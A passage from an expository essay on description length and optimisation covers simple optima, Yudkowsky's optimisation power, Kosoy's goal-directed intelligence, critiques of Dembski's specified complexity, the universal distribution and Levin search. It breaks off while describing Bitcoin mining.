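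The proof holds even though no computer could list the settings of 10,000 switches, because description length doesn't depend on running time. The constant c is a bigger problem in practice. The instructions for listing and sorting would almost certainly take more than 20 bits, so the bound rules out no code for the twenty-switch lock. For this reason, Dingle and Hutter expect their results to show up mainly in larger objects.

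Whether Ord's route is a complex solution, as he described it, depends on where the map came from. If a short program generates the positions of the cities, a slightly longer one can generate the map, try every route and print the shortest. The best route then has a short description, like the string of zeros, and the two problems differ only in how long the answer takes to compute. If the distances between cities are random, the route can be complicated in the strict sense too.

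A proof can have a short description for the same reason. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The known proofs rely on computers to check hundreds of cases. But a short program could go through every possible proof in order and print the first correct one, so that proof has a short description.

### Four pairings of problem and optimum

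The bound is only an upper limit, so it allows a complicated problem to have a simple optimum. Dingle and Hutter go through the four combinations of simple or complicated problem with simple or complicated optimum.

Getting as many of n switches up as possible is a simple problem with a simple optimum. The best setting has them all up, which is simple, as the bound requires. The worst has them all down, and the bound applies to it too, because the last position in a list of the 2ⁿ settings, ranked from best to worst, is as easy to specify as the first. The best and worst outcomes are both simple whenever the space and the objective are simple.

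The optimum of a simple problem can look complicated, but it still has a short description. For example, if the objective counts how many switches match the binary digits of π, the best setting looks random but is just the digits of π. Dingle and Hutter think such disguised patterns may be uncommon in physics, where the usual objectives are unlikely to contain a universal computer. In an earlier version of the argument, *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022), Dingle names chaotic systems as a possible exception.

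An optimum can be truly complicated only if the objective or the space is complicated. Dingle and Hutter's example of a complicated objective is assigning n people to n jobs, given a table of how well each person suits each job. With 100 people and a random 20-bit number for each entry, the table takes 200,000 bits to describe. The best assignment takes about 525 bits, as much as a typical one of the 100! possibilities. A complicated space can also make the optimum complicated, even if the objective is simple. If only a thousand random settings of the lock are allowed, the one with the most switches up will still look random and have a long description.

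The assignment problem also exposes a weakness in Dingle and Hutter's test for telling simple optima from complicated ones. The test measures the fraction of the problem's description that is still needed once the best outcome is known. If the objective counts matches with a random string, the fraction is close to 0, because the best outcome is the string itself. They argue that when the fraction is close to 1, the best outcome must be simple. In the example with 100 people, knowing the best assignment saves about 525 of the table's 200,000 bits, so the fraction is 0.997, yet the assignment is as complicated as a typical assignment of 100 people. A fraction near 1 shows only that the optimum is simple *compared with the problem*. Whether it is simple in absolute terms depends on the number of bits saved.

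The remaining combination is a complicated problem with a simple optimum. Dingle and Hutter adapt the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. In terms of switches, each pair has a random payment, say a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,024, which you receive if both switches are up. With 100 switches there are 4,950 pairs, so the list of payments takes 49,500 bits to describe. But every payment is positive, so the best setting has all the switches up, whatever the amounts are. If some payments are randomly turned into penalties, the best setting depends on the amounts and is usually complicated.

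The payments still affect how the other settings rank. The second-best setting has one switch down, the one whose pairs pay the least in total, and finding it requires adding up the payments. So a full description of someone's preferences can take tens of thousands of bits even when "all switches up" specifies what they most want. Anyone who argues that an outcome is complicated because the preferences behind it are complicated has to show that the details of those preferences change which outcome ranks first.

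Dingle and Hutter also argue from RNA folding that complicated problems in nature often have simple optima. They suggest searching for these optima by sampling from the universal distribution, which favours solutions with short descriptions.

### When different goals share a best outcome

If simple goals have simple best outcomes, and few outcomes are simple, different simple goals should share a best outcome more often than by chance. Dingle makes this argument in both the earlier paper and the one with Hutter. If two goals assign random values to the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings of the lock, the chance that the same setting is best for both is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If both goals are simple, their best settings come from a much smaller set of S simple ones, so by the paper's estimate the chance of a match is 1 in S.

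For example, someone might want as many switches up as possible, the longest unbroken run of raised switches, or the largest number when the setting is read in binary. All three goals have the same best setting, with every switch up.

The figure of 1 in S assumes that each best setting is drawn independently from the simple ones, all equally likely. If some were likelier than others, a match would be more likely, just as two strangers are more likely to share a surname in a country where a few surnames are very common. The independence assumption matters more, because related objectives can have a much lower or higher chance of matching. Dingle points out that if one objective is the negative of another, the best outcome for one is the worst for the other. If one objective is double another, a match is certain, because doubling every score doesn't change which outcome is best. Dingle and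 Hutter include a similar case among their motivating examples. Another of their examples is an arrangement of points on a sphere that is optimal for a range of energy functions. These functions may share an optimum because they have similar shapes, in which case the match is little evidence that simple outcomes are scarce.

Even if independence holds, the chance of a match may be tiny. Suppose the program that finds each best setting is at most 100 bits long. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs up to that length, so S could be almost as large, and the guaranteed chance of a match would be about 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰. That is far higher than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but still too low to give us reason to expect a match. Dingle and Hutter acknowledge that the chance may be low. Their argument supports the claim that matches are more common among simple objectives than random ones, but doesn't show that matches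 are common.

Dingle and Hutter extend the argument to outcomes that come near the top without coming first. They put the chance that the best outcome for one simple goal is among the best r outcomes for another at r in S. The argument works only while r is small, because outcomes further down the list need not be simple.

The same reasoning applies to the bottom of the list, where the outcomes are just as simple. If the second goal is to have as many neighbouring switches as possible in different positions, the setting with every switch up is the worst possible. If the second goal is to match an alternating pattern of up and down, that setting gets exactly half the switches right, the same as tossing coins would on average.

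## Some complicated outcome or a particular one

Rogero qualifies his claim in a footnote. He thinks you can probably get something arbitrarily complicated if you don't care what it is, but that it's hard to get one particular complicated thing when it can vary in many ways. His example of something complicated is the jumble HCHPWTRSCK. Anyone who presses ten letter keys at random will almost certainly get a jumble, but the chance of getting that one is 1 in 26¹⁰, or about 1 in 141 trillion.

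Despite its obvious pattern, ABABABABAB also has a 1 in 141 trillion chance of coming up, so both strings are 47-bit targets with random typing as the baseline. The footnote is right that a particular jumble is much harder to get than any jumble at all, but only because it is one string, while nearly all strings are jumbles.

### Counting the complicated settings

How many settings of the lock with 10,000 switches are complicated? If a program can shorten a string of n bits by more than c bits, the program is at most n − c − 1 bits long. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so the number of programs this short is at most

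1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2ᶜ of them can be printed by a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself.

With c = 10, fewer than 1 in 1,024 settings of the lock have a description shorter than 9,990 bits. Someone who flips a coin for each switch will get a complicated setting more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If any complicated setting will do, hitting the target takes at most 0.0014 bits of optimisation.

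Getting *something simple* is much harder. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs are 1,000 bits long or shorter, so fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ settings have descriptions that short. The true number isn't far below this limit, because a program can contain the positions of nearly 1,000 switches and set all the others to down, and each choice of positions gives a different setting. Hitting one of these simple settings, no matter which, therefore takes about 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 bits of optimisation. For strings of n bits and descriptions of at most k bits, the figure is about n − k.

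| Target, with fair coins as the baseline | Settings that qualify | Bits needed to hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Some setting with a description of at least 9,990 bits | more than 99.9% | under 0.002 |
| Some setting with a description of at most 1,000 bits | about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 9,000 |
| Every switch down | 1 | 10,000 |
| One particular random setting | 1 | 10,000 |

Under this baseline, Rogero's claim about specific things fails, because hitting a specific complicated setting takes exactly as many bits of optimisation as hitting a specific simple one. For *kinds* of setting, the claim is backwards. Hitting any one of the simple settings takes about 9,000 bits, while hitting any one of the complicated settings takes almost none.

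A random code is as hard to hit as a simple one even if the lock tolerates some mistakes. This may be a fairer comparison, because nobody who wants a complicated thing insists on getting every detail right. Suppose the lock opens when at least 9,000 of the 10,000 switches are correct. If the code has every switch up, this target takes about 5,300 bits to hit. If the code is random, we can swap the labels "up" and "down" on every switch whose correct position is down, so that the code reads "all up". Swapping the labels doesn't change any probabilities, because the coin is fair, so this target also takes about 5,300 bits. The same argument works however many mistakes the lock tolerates.

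It doesn't work if the baseline is biased, but a biased baseline needn't favour simple settings. If a spring under each switch leaves it down three times out of four, a random code with half its switches up is a 12,075-bit target. The code that alternates between up and down is also a 12,075-bit target, even though a few words describe it. The all-up code is simpler still and takes 20,000 bits, more than any other. The claim that simple targets are easier needs a baseline that favours short descriptions in general, such as the universal distribution, under which the last two rows of the table would have very different bit counts.

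### Targets named after the event

Counting bits of optimisation works only if somebody has already fixed the target. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* uses an example of thirty coin flips. If we extend it to 1,000 flips, we can take any result, claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit the mind with 1,000 bits of optimisation.

Hanson raised the general problem in a comment on *Optimization*. He wrote that we might explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference unless we start with a fairly narrow view of which preferences are likely. He found it interesting that this causes little trouble in practice.

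Yudkowsky replied that we come to believe in an optimiser when our beliefs about its preferences let us predict what will happen, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. He thought this usually works because most optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations, and because things of the same class, such as humans, tend to have similar preferences. Another commenter worried that our ideas about what an intelligent being should want come from our own preferences, so anyone who speculates about alien or artificial minds has to justify ruling out other preferences. The worry is fair, but if an optimiser's preferences are stable, new observations can test a guess about them wherever the guess came from.

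For example, we could use the first 500 of the 1,000 flips to guess the goal, and the other 500 to test the guess. If the first 500 match the binary digits of π, we might guess that somebody wants the digits of π, and predict that the next 500 flips will continue them. A fair coin would match that prediction once in 2⁵⁰⁰ attempts, and this time we named the target beforehand. If the first 500 flips look random, we can still claim that a mind wanted them, but that doesn't help us predict the rest.

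*Measuring Optimization Power* describes this as a kind of accounting. We use some of our evidence to support the idea that an optimiser exists, and some to work out what it wants and how powerful it is. What we then predict or explain has to be worth more than the evidence we used, which Yudkowsky calls making "an epistemic profit".

He adds that there must be no better description that leaves out the optimiser. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Talk of goals is useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict a narrow outcome, as when a friend drives through an unfamiliar city to the airport.

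### Paying for the description

There is an exact version of this accounting, and it works even if we choose the description after seeing the result. Take the improbability of the result x under the baseline P, in bits, and subtract the length of its shortest description:

S(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x).

Call S(x) the *surplus*. If x really came from P, the probability that the surplus is b bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵇ.

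The proof uses a version of K in which every program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Suppose we feed coin tosses into a computer, one bit at a time, until they form a complete program. The chance that they form a particular program of length L is 2⁻ᴸ. The tosses can form only one program, so these chances add up to at most 1. Different strings have different shortest programs, so the sum of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ over all strings x is also at most 1.

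If x has a surplus of at least b bits, then P(x) is at most 2⁻ᵇ × 2^(−K(x)). The sum of P(x) over all such strings is at most 2⁻ᵇ.

Suppose 1,000 flips of a fair coin all land heads, and the shortest program that prints 1,000 heads is 50 bits long. The surplus is 1,000 − 50 = 950 bits, and the chance of a surplus that large is at most 1 in 2⁹⁵⁰. Most results need a program of about 1,000 bits, so their surplus is around zero, or slightly negative because the program needs extra bits to mark its end.

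The same proof works for targets with many outcomes, if we replace P(x) with the probability of the whole target and K(x) with the length of the target's description. Getting at least 900 heads in 1,000 flips has an improbability of about 535 bits. If it takes 60 bits to describe the target "at least 900 heads", the surplus is 475 bits. For Yudkowsky's measure, this means taking the optimisation power and subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal and the level reached.

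*Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) explains why it can be legitimate to search for a short description of a result after seeing it. There are few simple events, so even the chance that at least one of the very improbable ones happens is small. For example, fewer than 2¹⁰¹ events have descriptions of up to 100 bits. If each has a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰⁰, the chance that at least one of them happens is below 1 in 2⁹⁹. We can define this combined event before the experiment without listing its members.

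The test is unreliable for strings as short as thirty flips because the result depends too much on the choice of programming language. In many languages, the shortest program that prints thirty heads is longer than thirty bits. For 1,000 heads, the shortest program is clearly shorter than 1,000 bits in any ordinary language.

We could instead ignore simplicity and count only targets that somebody specified in advance. But it's often unclear what counts as specified in advance, so *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* concludes that we would be replacing one problematic requirement with another. It also suggests combining the two by using the conditional description length, given all the information available before the experiment.

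This makes a big difference for complicated goals. Suppose a stranger walks up to the lock with 10,000 switches and sets its random code on the first try. The code takes about 10,000 bits to describe, so the surplus is around zero. But if the manufacturer has a card with the code written on it, the description given the card is tiny, and the surplus is almost 10,000 bits. The proof holds as long as the card existed before the stranger's attempt. If somebody could write the card afterwards, every setting would have a surplus of almost 10,000 bits.

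If no record of the code exists, we can't tell the stranger's setting from coin flips, but the stranger still hit a 10,000-bit target. A complicated goal that nobody has recorded is harder to *recognise* from its result than a simple one, which may be part of why complicated goals seem to need more optimisation.

Nobody can compute K in general, but any program we find for x gives an upper limit on K(x), so the surplus we calculate can't be larger than the true surplus.

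### Charging an agent for its goal

Hanson's problem also applies to agents. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does after each possible series of observations. Any policy, however foolish, is the best possible one for some goal, because we can invent a goal that rewards the agent for following exactly that policy. It can also be the best possible one for an agent with a sensible goal and a strange belief, such as that any departure from the policy leads to disaster.

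The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure called *goal-directed intelligence*, which charges for both tricks. Let π be the policy, U a goal in the form of a utility function, and ζ a set of beliefs about the environment. Now consider every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π, given those beliefs. Kosoy's measure gives π a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some choice of U and ζ, all these policies satisfy

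K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

The term K(U) accounts for the goal, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) accounts for the beliefs. The second term is the KL divergence between ζ and ζ₀, a standard set of beliefs that favours simple environments, and it is very large when ζ is dogmatic. So g is the number of bits by which the length of even the shortest equally good policy exceeds K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ).

A goal that only rewards following π takes about as long to describe as π itself. The policies that do at least as well as π include π, so the left side is at most K(π) for at least one of them, and g comes out at about zero. A reader objected that a small fixed program can always turn such a goal into a policy, so a policy could never be much more complicated than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived goal, which is why the measure rules it out. A policy counts as intelligent only if some other goal explains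 it in far fewer bits.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* also compares the complexity of an agent's behaviour with the complexity of a goal for which that behaviour is optimal. It notes that the contrived goal limits how complicated the simplest such goal can be, but nothing similar limits how simple it can be.

Dingle and Hutter's bound suggests that a policy can't be much more complicated than its goal, because under the bound the best policy's description is barely longer than those of the goal and the beliefs together. Kosoy saw this difficulty and at first concluded that the measure had to account for computation as well.

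In that version, a measure C replaces K. It combines the length of a program with the time and memory needed to work out the policy beforehand and to run it. C counts the logarithm of each time, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. A large gap can then arise, as in chess. A short program can encode the rules and quickly determine who has won, but a program that plays well needs a long search or a great deal of stored knowledge.

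Kosoy later realised that the original definition can work without a penalty for computation. The standard beliefs ζ₀ are impossible to compute, so no ordinary program can search for the best policy under them. But without the penalty, a perfectly goal-directed policy is also impossible to compute, so the version with the penalty seems better suited to agents that could exist.

Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, the measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power, with policies as the outcomes and a baseline that halves a policy's probability for every extra bit of complexity. Complicated policies are therefore hard to hit by definition. The measure helps separate real goals from contrived ones, but we can't use it to find out whether complicated policies are rarer when nobody is optimising.

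It also doesn't always identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is intelligent enough and two goals both explain it this well, the best policy for one goal will be nearly the best for the other. A reader pointed out that two different goals can still have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behaviour that serves the agent's goal, which doesn't always require knowing what the goal is. Kosoy also thought the formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might be true.

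### Specified complexity

William Dembski, a theologian and mathematician, argued that an intelligent designer made living things. He claims that an event shows design if it has *specified complexity*, which means that it is very improbable and fits a pattern we can identify independently of the event. He uses "complex" to mean improbable, so a run of 1,000 heads is complex even though its description is short.

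One of his examples is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who had to decide fairly which party came first on the ballot. Caputo, a Democrat, put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. If he had tossed a fair coin each time, the chance of the Democrats coming first at least 40 times would have been 42 in 2⁴¹, or about 1 in 52 billion.

Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, reach a similar conclusion from description length. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that a 10-bit program can print a record like Caputo's. The probability that 41 fair coin tosses produce a string with a description that short is at most 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Ten bits is optimistic, since it takes more than five just to specify which election had the Republicans first. But anyone could have suspected before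 the first election that an official might favour his own party, so the probability needs little or no correction for choosing the pattern after seeing the results. Either way, it is reasonable to reject the hypothesis that the coin was fair.

Dembski compares a proper pattern to a target that somebody paints before an archer shoots. Elsberry and Shallit think he is more like someone who finds an arrow in a wall and looks for an excuse to paint a target around it. They add that if the elections continue and the Republicans come first again, we can change "at most one Republican" to "at most two", and if we keep making such changes, some pattern will fit any record.

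Dembski answers that specified complexity is holistic, so we can't build it up in small steps. It works better to subtract the length of the outcome's description from its improbability, with both measured in bits. In 1,000 elections, locating a single exception takes about 10 bits, which leaves about 990 of the 1,000 bits of improbability. Locating 500 exceptions scattered at random takes about 995 bits, which leaves about 5.

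Counting the bits in a description also lets us handle mistakes sensibly. Another of Dembski's examples is a string of 1,000 bits, based on the film *Contact*, that is supposed to represent the prime numbers from 2 to 89 as blocks of ones. Elsberry and Shallit found that the string printed in his book leaves out 59, so strictly speaking it doesn't fit the pattern. But we can still describe it as the same pattern without 59, which makes the description slightly longer.

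Dembski's later work makes a similar correction. In *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014) measure the surplus −log₂ P(x) − K(x|C), where K(x|C) is the description length of x given background information C. They show that high values are improbable, as we would expect from the proof above. *Order, Organization, and Randomness* calls the measure a mathematical hybrid, which is fair, since only the improbability depends on the baseline.

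If the baseline is fair coin flips and there is no background, the surplus is the length of the string minus the length of its description. Kolmogorov's theory already included this quantity, called *deficiency in randomness*. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) agrees with Elsberry and Shallit's earlier suggestion that this measure is far more satisfactory than Dembski's original one. On this view, there is no need for his proposed "law of conservation of information", which holds that natural causes can't generate specified complexity.

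The mathematics of the surplus is sound, but it applies to one baseline at a time. Elsberry and Shallit calculate the improbability of the prime-number string in several ways. It is 1,000 bits if ones and zeros are equally likely, but only 158 bits if each bit is a one 97.7 per cent of the time, as in the string itself. If the source picks 24 primes below 100 at random and writes each as a block of ones, it is about 111 bits. Dembski treats anything less likely than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, or about 500 bits, as beyond the reach of chance in the history of the universe, and only the first calculation passes that threshold.

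The choice of baseline matters even more in Dembski's main biological example, the whip-like tail that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to swim. He estimates the chance that the right proteins would come together at random. Part of the calculation relies on a guess that ten different proteins could do the job of each one required. Elsberry and Shallit point out that changing ten to eleven raises the probability by about eleven orders of magnitude, and that with 22 or more the result no longer passes his threshold. They add that no reputable biologist thinks the tail arose by random assembly, which is the hypothesis that a huge surplus against this baseline would reject.

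Elsberry and Shallit also give simple processes that produce as much specified complexity as one likes. One starts with an empty string and repeatedly tosses a coin, adding a 0 to both ends for tails or a 1 to both ends for heads. After n tosses, the string is 2n bits long and reads the same in both directions. Only 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ strings of that length do so, which makes the pattern an n-bit target if the baseline is a fair coin toss for each bit, but a few lines of code can produce it every time.

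Another of their programs picks at random from the shortest round trips through a square grid of cities. On a grid of 200 by 200, the result has more than 500,000 bits of specified complexity compared with a random ordering of the cities, but the program's only input is the number 100. Nature also has examples, such as symmetrical ice crystals, fungi that grow in rings, and stones sorted into circles and polygons by repeated freezing and thawing. These patterns would be extremely improbable if every grain or molecule landed in a random place.

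A large surplus is therefore good evidence that the result didn't come from the baseline. Elsberry and Shallit suggest that if specified complexity detects anything, it detects the output of simple computation, which physical and chemical processes may well perform without intelligence. To conclude that somebody *intended* the result, we have to compare how well intention and the other explanations account for it, and how plausible each was beforehand.

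In Caputo's case, rejecting the fair coin leaves many possibilities. Elsberry and Shallit suggest, not entirely seriously, that a gangster held a gun to his head, that a brain disease stopped him from writing "Republican", or that he used a two-headed coin from his son's magic set without noticing. Deliberate cheating seems much more likely, but we know this from our experience of officials and elections, not from the record alone. A list of 41 consecutive days in California, with one earthquake above magnitude 6, could have the same pattern, and nobody would conclude that someone had planned the 40 quiet days.

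In 1967, Jocelyn Bell discovered a radio source that pulsed every 1.337 seconds. At least once, her team followed it for thirty minutes, or about 1,340 pulses. Random noise would be extremely unlikely to produce such a regular signal, and the team considered an intelligent source, naming the signal LGM-1 for "little green men". They then found similar signals from widely separated parts of the sky. That made a single intelligent source less likely, and several independent ones seemed implausible. Astronomers now attribute the pulses to spinning neutron stars.

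## Searching in order of description length

Someone who presses ten letter keys at random is as likely to type ABABABABAB as HCHPWTRSCK. The odds change if a computer runs the keystrokes as a program. A short program can print AB five thousand times, and random typing will produce that program far sooner than one that prints a particular jumble of 10,000 letters.

### Random programs as the baseline

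Suppose again that a computer reads fair coin tosses until they form a complete program, and then runs it. The *universal distribution* gives each output x the probability that this procedure prints x and halts. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so

m(x) = the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs that print x,

where L is the length of each program in turn. The computer has to be universal, which means that it can imitate any other computer if it gets the right program. Some programs never halt, so the probabilities of all the outputs add up to less than 1. Solomonoff studied this distribution in 1964 as a basis for prediction, according to Marcus Hutter's 2007 guide to algorithmic information theory. (This is the Hutter who later worked with Dingle on the complexity of optima.)

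The *coding theorem* links the distribution to description length by stating that m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor that is the same for every x. Leonid Levin proved it, and *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also cites independent work by Chaitin.

The probability m(x) can't be smaller than 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program for x contributes that much on its own. The theorem implies that m(x) can't be larger than this by more than a constant factor. Suppose the shortest program we know for x has 100 bits, but 2²⁰ different programs of that length all print x. Together they give x a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰, so x must also have a program of roughly 80 bits, up to the constant, even if nobody has found it.

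To construct that program, we run all programs side by side and, for each output, keep a running total of the probability of the programs that have printed it so far. Whenever an output's total reaches a new, higher power of two, 2⁻ᵏ, we give that output a codeword of k + 1 bits. The codewords for x get shorter as its total rises, and together they use at most a fraction m(x) of the available codes. These fractions add up to at most 1 across all outputs, so the codes never run out. Anyone with a codeword for x can recover x by repeating the procedure until it assigns that codeword. The instructions for this have some fixed length c, so together with the shortest codeword they make a program for x of at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 + c bits.

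*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also gives a conditional version of the theorem, in which every program can read extra information y. The probability of x is then about 2^(−K(x|y)).

Short programs come up more often in this set-up because each extra bit halves the chance that the coins will produce the whole program. Outputs with short programs therefore come up more often too, although nothing in the set-up favours simplicity directly. So a baseline that favours short descriptions doesn't have to be an arbitrary choice of measure, because a definite machine would produce it. This doesn't settle whether anything in the world resembles a computer fed with coin tosses.

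Let such a machine set the lock with 10,000 switches, and let every program read the number 10,000. The targets then cost the following, give or take a constant that depends on the programming language:

| Target | Bits needed to hit it, with random programs as the baseline |
|---|---|
| Every switch down | a few dozen |
| The first 1,000 switches in one particular random pattern and the rest down | about 1,000 |
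| One particular random setting | about 10,000 |
| Some setting with a description of at least 9,990 bits | a few dozen |

When coins set the switches directly, hitting each of the first three targets takes 10,000 bits of optimisation. When random programs set them, hitting a specific setting takes as many bits as there are in its shortest description. So Rogero's claim is true under this baseline, and a more complicated setting takes one more bit of optimisation for every extra bit of description.

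His footnote is also correct. One possible program copies the next 10,000 coin tosses onto the switches. If the instruction to copy is 40 bits long, about one random program in a trillion begins with it, and the resulting setting is almost certain to be complicated. So getting *some* complicated setting takes at most about 40 bits of optimisation, and would still take about 40 bits on a lock with a million switches.

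This is a special case of a theorem that Grünwald and Vitányi state. Up to a constant factor, the universal distribution gives every outcome at least as much probability as any computable distribution does. This holds because a random program has some chance of being one that samples from the computable distribution. The factor depends on the length of that distribution's description, which is short for fair coins.

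### How long a sampler waits

Dingle and Hutter turn these probabilities into waiting times. If each try succeeds with probability q, the average wait is 1/q tries. Flipping a coin for each of n switches takes 2ⁿ tries on average to hit the best setting, while running random programs takes about 2ᴷ, where K is the description length of the best setting given n.

If a lock has 100 switches and its code has a 30-bit description, setting the switches by coin flips takes about 2¹⁰⁰ (1.3 × 10³⁰) tries on average, while generating the settings with random programs takes about a billion. If the code is random, the programs also need about 2¹⁰⁰ tries, multiplied by a constant. Dingle and Hutter conclude that sampling with random programs is much faster when the best outcome is simple and not much slower when it is complicated.

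Whether trying random programs is "not much slower" than flipping coins depends on the constant. If the instruction for copying coin tosses is 40 bits long, the search could be a trillion times slower. A searcher can avoid most of that loss by alternating between random programs and plain coin flips, which takes at most about twice as many tries as the better method alone.

They also mention that someone looking for the *best* outcome may come across it early and never know that there is nothing better, whereas someone trying codes on a lock knows the code is right when the lock opens.

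Dingle and Hutter's result counts tries and, as they acknowledge, ignores the computing needed to generate them. This omission is serious because some random programs never halt, so a single try may last forever. A try that does end may contain an enormous search. If a short program generated the map for Ord's travelling salesman, one of the sampler's programs may find the best route by trying every route. Their formula counts that whole search as one try, even if it takes longer than the age of the universe.

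### Levin search

Levin found a way to search through programs that takes running time into account. Hutter's guide introduces it with an example in which we have two methods and don't know which is faster. We can run both in parallel at half speed and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster method alone.

*Levin search* does the same with all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the time, and a program of L bits gets a share of 2⁻ᴸ. The search also needs a quick way to check answers, because a random program may print anything. In the version that Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, calls SEARCH, the work proceeds in phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

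1. Run every program shorter than i bits for 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps, where L is its length.
2. Check whether anything it prints solves the problem.
3. Stop if it does. If no program succeeds, start the next phase, in which every program gets twice as long.

In phase 40, a 10-bit program gets about a billion steps, a 30-bit program gets 1,024 and a 39-bit program gets two. A program that never halts can't hold up the others, because it uses only its own allowance. Since the shares add up to at most 1, phase 40 takes no more than 2⁴⁰ steps in total.

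Suppose a 30-bit program can find the solution in 1,000 steps, including the time to check it. In phase 39 it gets only 512 steps, but in phase 40 it gets enough. All the phases up to that point take fewer than 2⁴¹ steps, or about 2.2 trillion. In general, if some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin search solves it in fewer than

4 × 2ᴸ × t

steps, not counting the overhead of switching between programs. The factor of 4 comes from working in phases, and Hutter gives a bound of 2ᴸ × t for a version that runs all the programs in parallel.

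The searcher doesn't have to know which program will work, or even that one exists. If there is a fast way to factor large numbers, Levin search already uses it, even if nobody has discovered it yet. The search is slower than the method alone by a constant multiple, however large the numbers get. That multiple is 2ᴸ, where L is the method's length in bits, so for a 1,000-bit method it is about 10³⁰¹.

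Hutter describes another algorithm that reduces this factor to 5. It searches for proofs that some program gives the same answers as the original method within a certain time, and spends most of its time on the fastest program it has found so far. However, it has to find the proof first, which takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the proof's length. The description's length therefore adds a constant to the running time instead of multiplying it. This is a great improvement for large enough problems, but Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous".

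A constant factor can be very large. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proposed a schedule cruder than SEARCH. It gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second step of those left over, and so on, so the hundredth program gets one step in 2¹⁰⁰. Hutter points out that SEARCH is itself one of the programs on the list, which means the cruder schedule is slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor. That factor is 2 to the power of SEARCH's position on the list.

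Levin search also depends on checking answers quickly. This is easy for a lock but harder for a program that plays a game of chance, because it may win one round and lose the next. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the search to such tasks.

### Charging for time as well as length

Levin's bound suggests a measure of difficulty that includes both the length of a program and its running time. *Time-bounded complexity*, written Kt(x), is the smallest value of

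L + log₂ t

over all programs that print x, where L is the program's length and t is its number of steps. (*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) rounds the logarithm up to a whole number.) A program that is one bit longer but runs in half the time scores the same. Levin search finds a program for x in at most a constant times 2 to the power of Kt(x) steps, as Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, sets out.

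Unlike K, Kt is computable. To find out whether Kt(x) is below 50, we only need to run programs shorter than 50 bits, each for a limited number of steps. A program that runs past its limit can't bring Kt(x) below 50, so we don't need to know whether it ever halts.

Suppose a 200-bit program can print the first 10,000 binary digits of π in 100 million steps. The steps add 27 bits, so the digits have a Kt of at most 227. A program that prints 10,000 random coin tosses can almost certainly do little better than quote them, which takes about 10,000 bits and hardly any time. The digits of π are therefore much simpler than the coin tosses, whether or not running time is counted.

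In this formula, a century of computing at a billion steps a second adds only 62 bits, about as much as eight characters of text. The figure is low because each extra bit of description doubles the work of an unguided search, so eight more characters multiply the work by about as much as a century of computing does. The fair comparison is between 2ᴸ and t, and for programs of more than a few hundred bits, 2ᴸ is larger than any feasible running time.

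In the 1980s, Solomonoff used a similar trade-off to measure how far a problem is from what a particular problem-solver can already do. If the solver gives the right solution probability p, and generating and testing that solution takes t steps, then the *conceptual jump size* is t/p. When p = 2⁻ᴸ, this equals Levin's 2ᴸ × t.

However, p depends on the solver and can change with experience. If a solution combines three ideas, each 20 bits long, finding all three at once takes about 2⁶⁰ tries, or more than a billion billion. Solving three easier problems that each require one of the ideas would take about three million tries in total. If the solver then gives each idea a 5-bit name, the combined solution is only 15 bits long, and finding it takes about 33,000 more tries.

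The solution is still as complicated when measured from scratch, but the solver reaches it in small steps. Hutter's guide describes computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's practical variants of Levin search, which use training problems of increasing complexity and reuse parts of earlier solutions.

### A short description and 2⁷⁹ hashes

A target can have a short description and still take a lot of computation to reach. For example, a new Bitcoin block must have a hash below a set threshold, and all the computers mining Bitcoin together take about ten minutes of trial and error to find one.

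The network records transactions in blocks, and it pays whoever adds the next one. To add a block, a "miner" needs to find a number that passes a test when combined with the block's header. The header is a short summary of the block's contents and of the block before it. As *The mining process* describes, the miner applies a function called SHA-256 twice to the header and number together, and wins if the result, a 256-bit number called a hash, is below a threshold.

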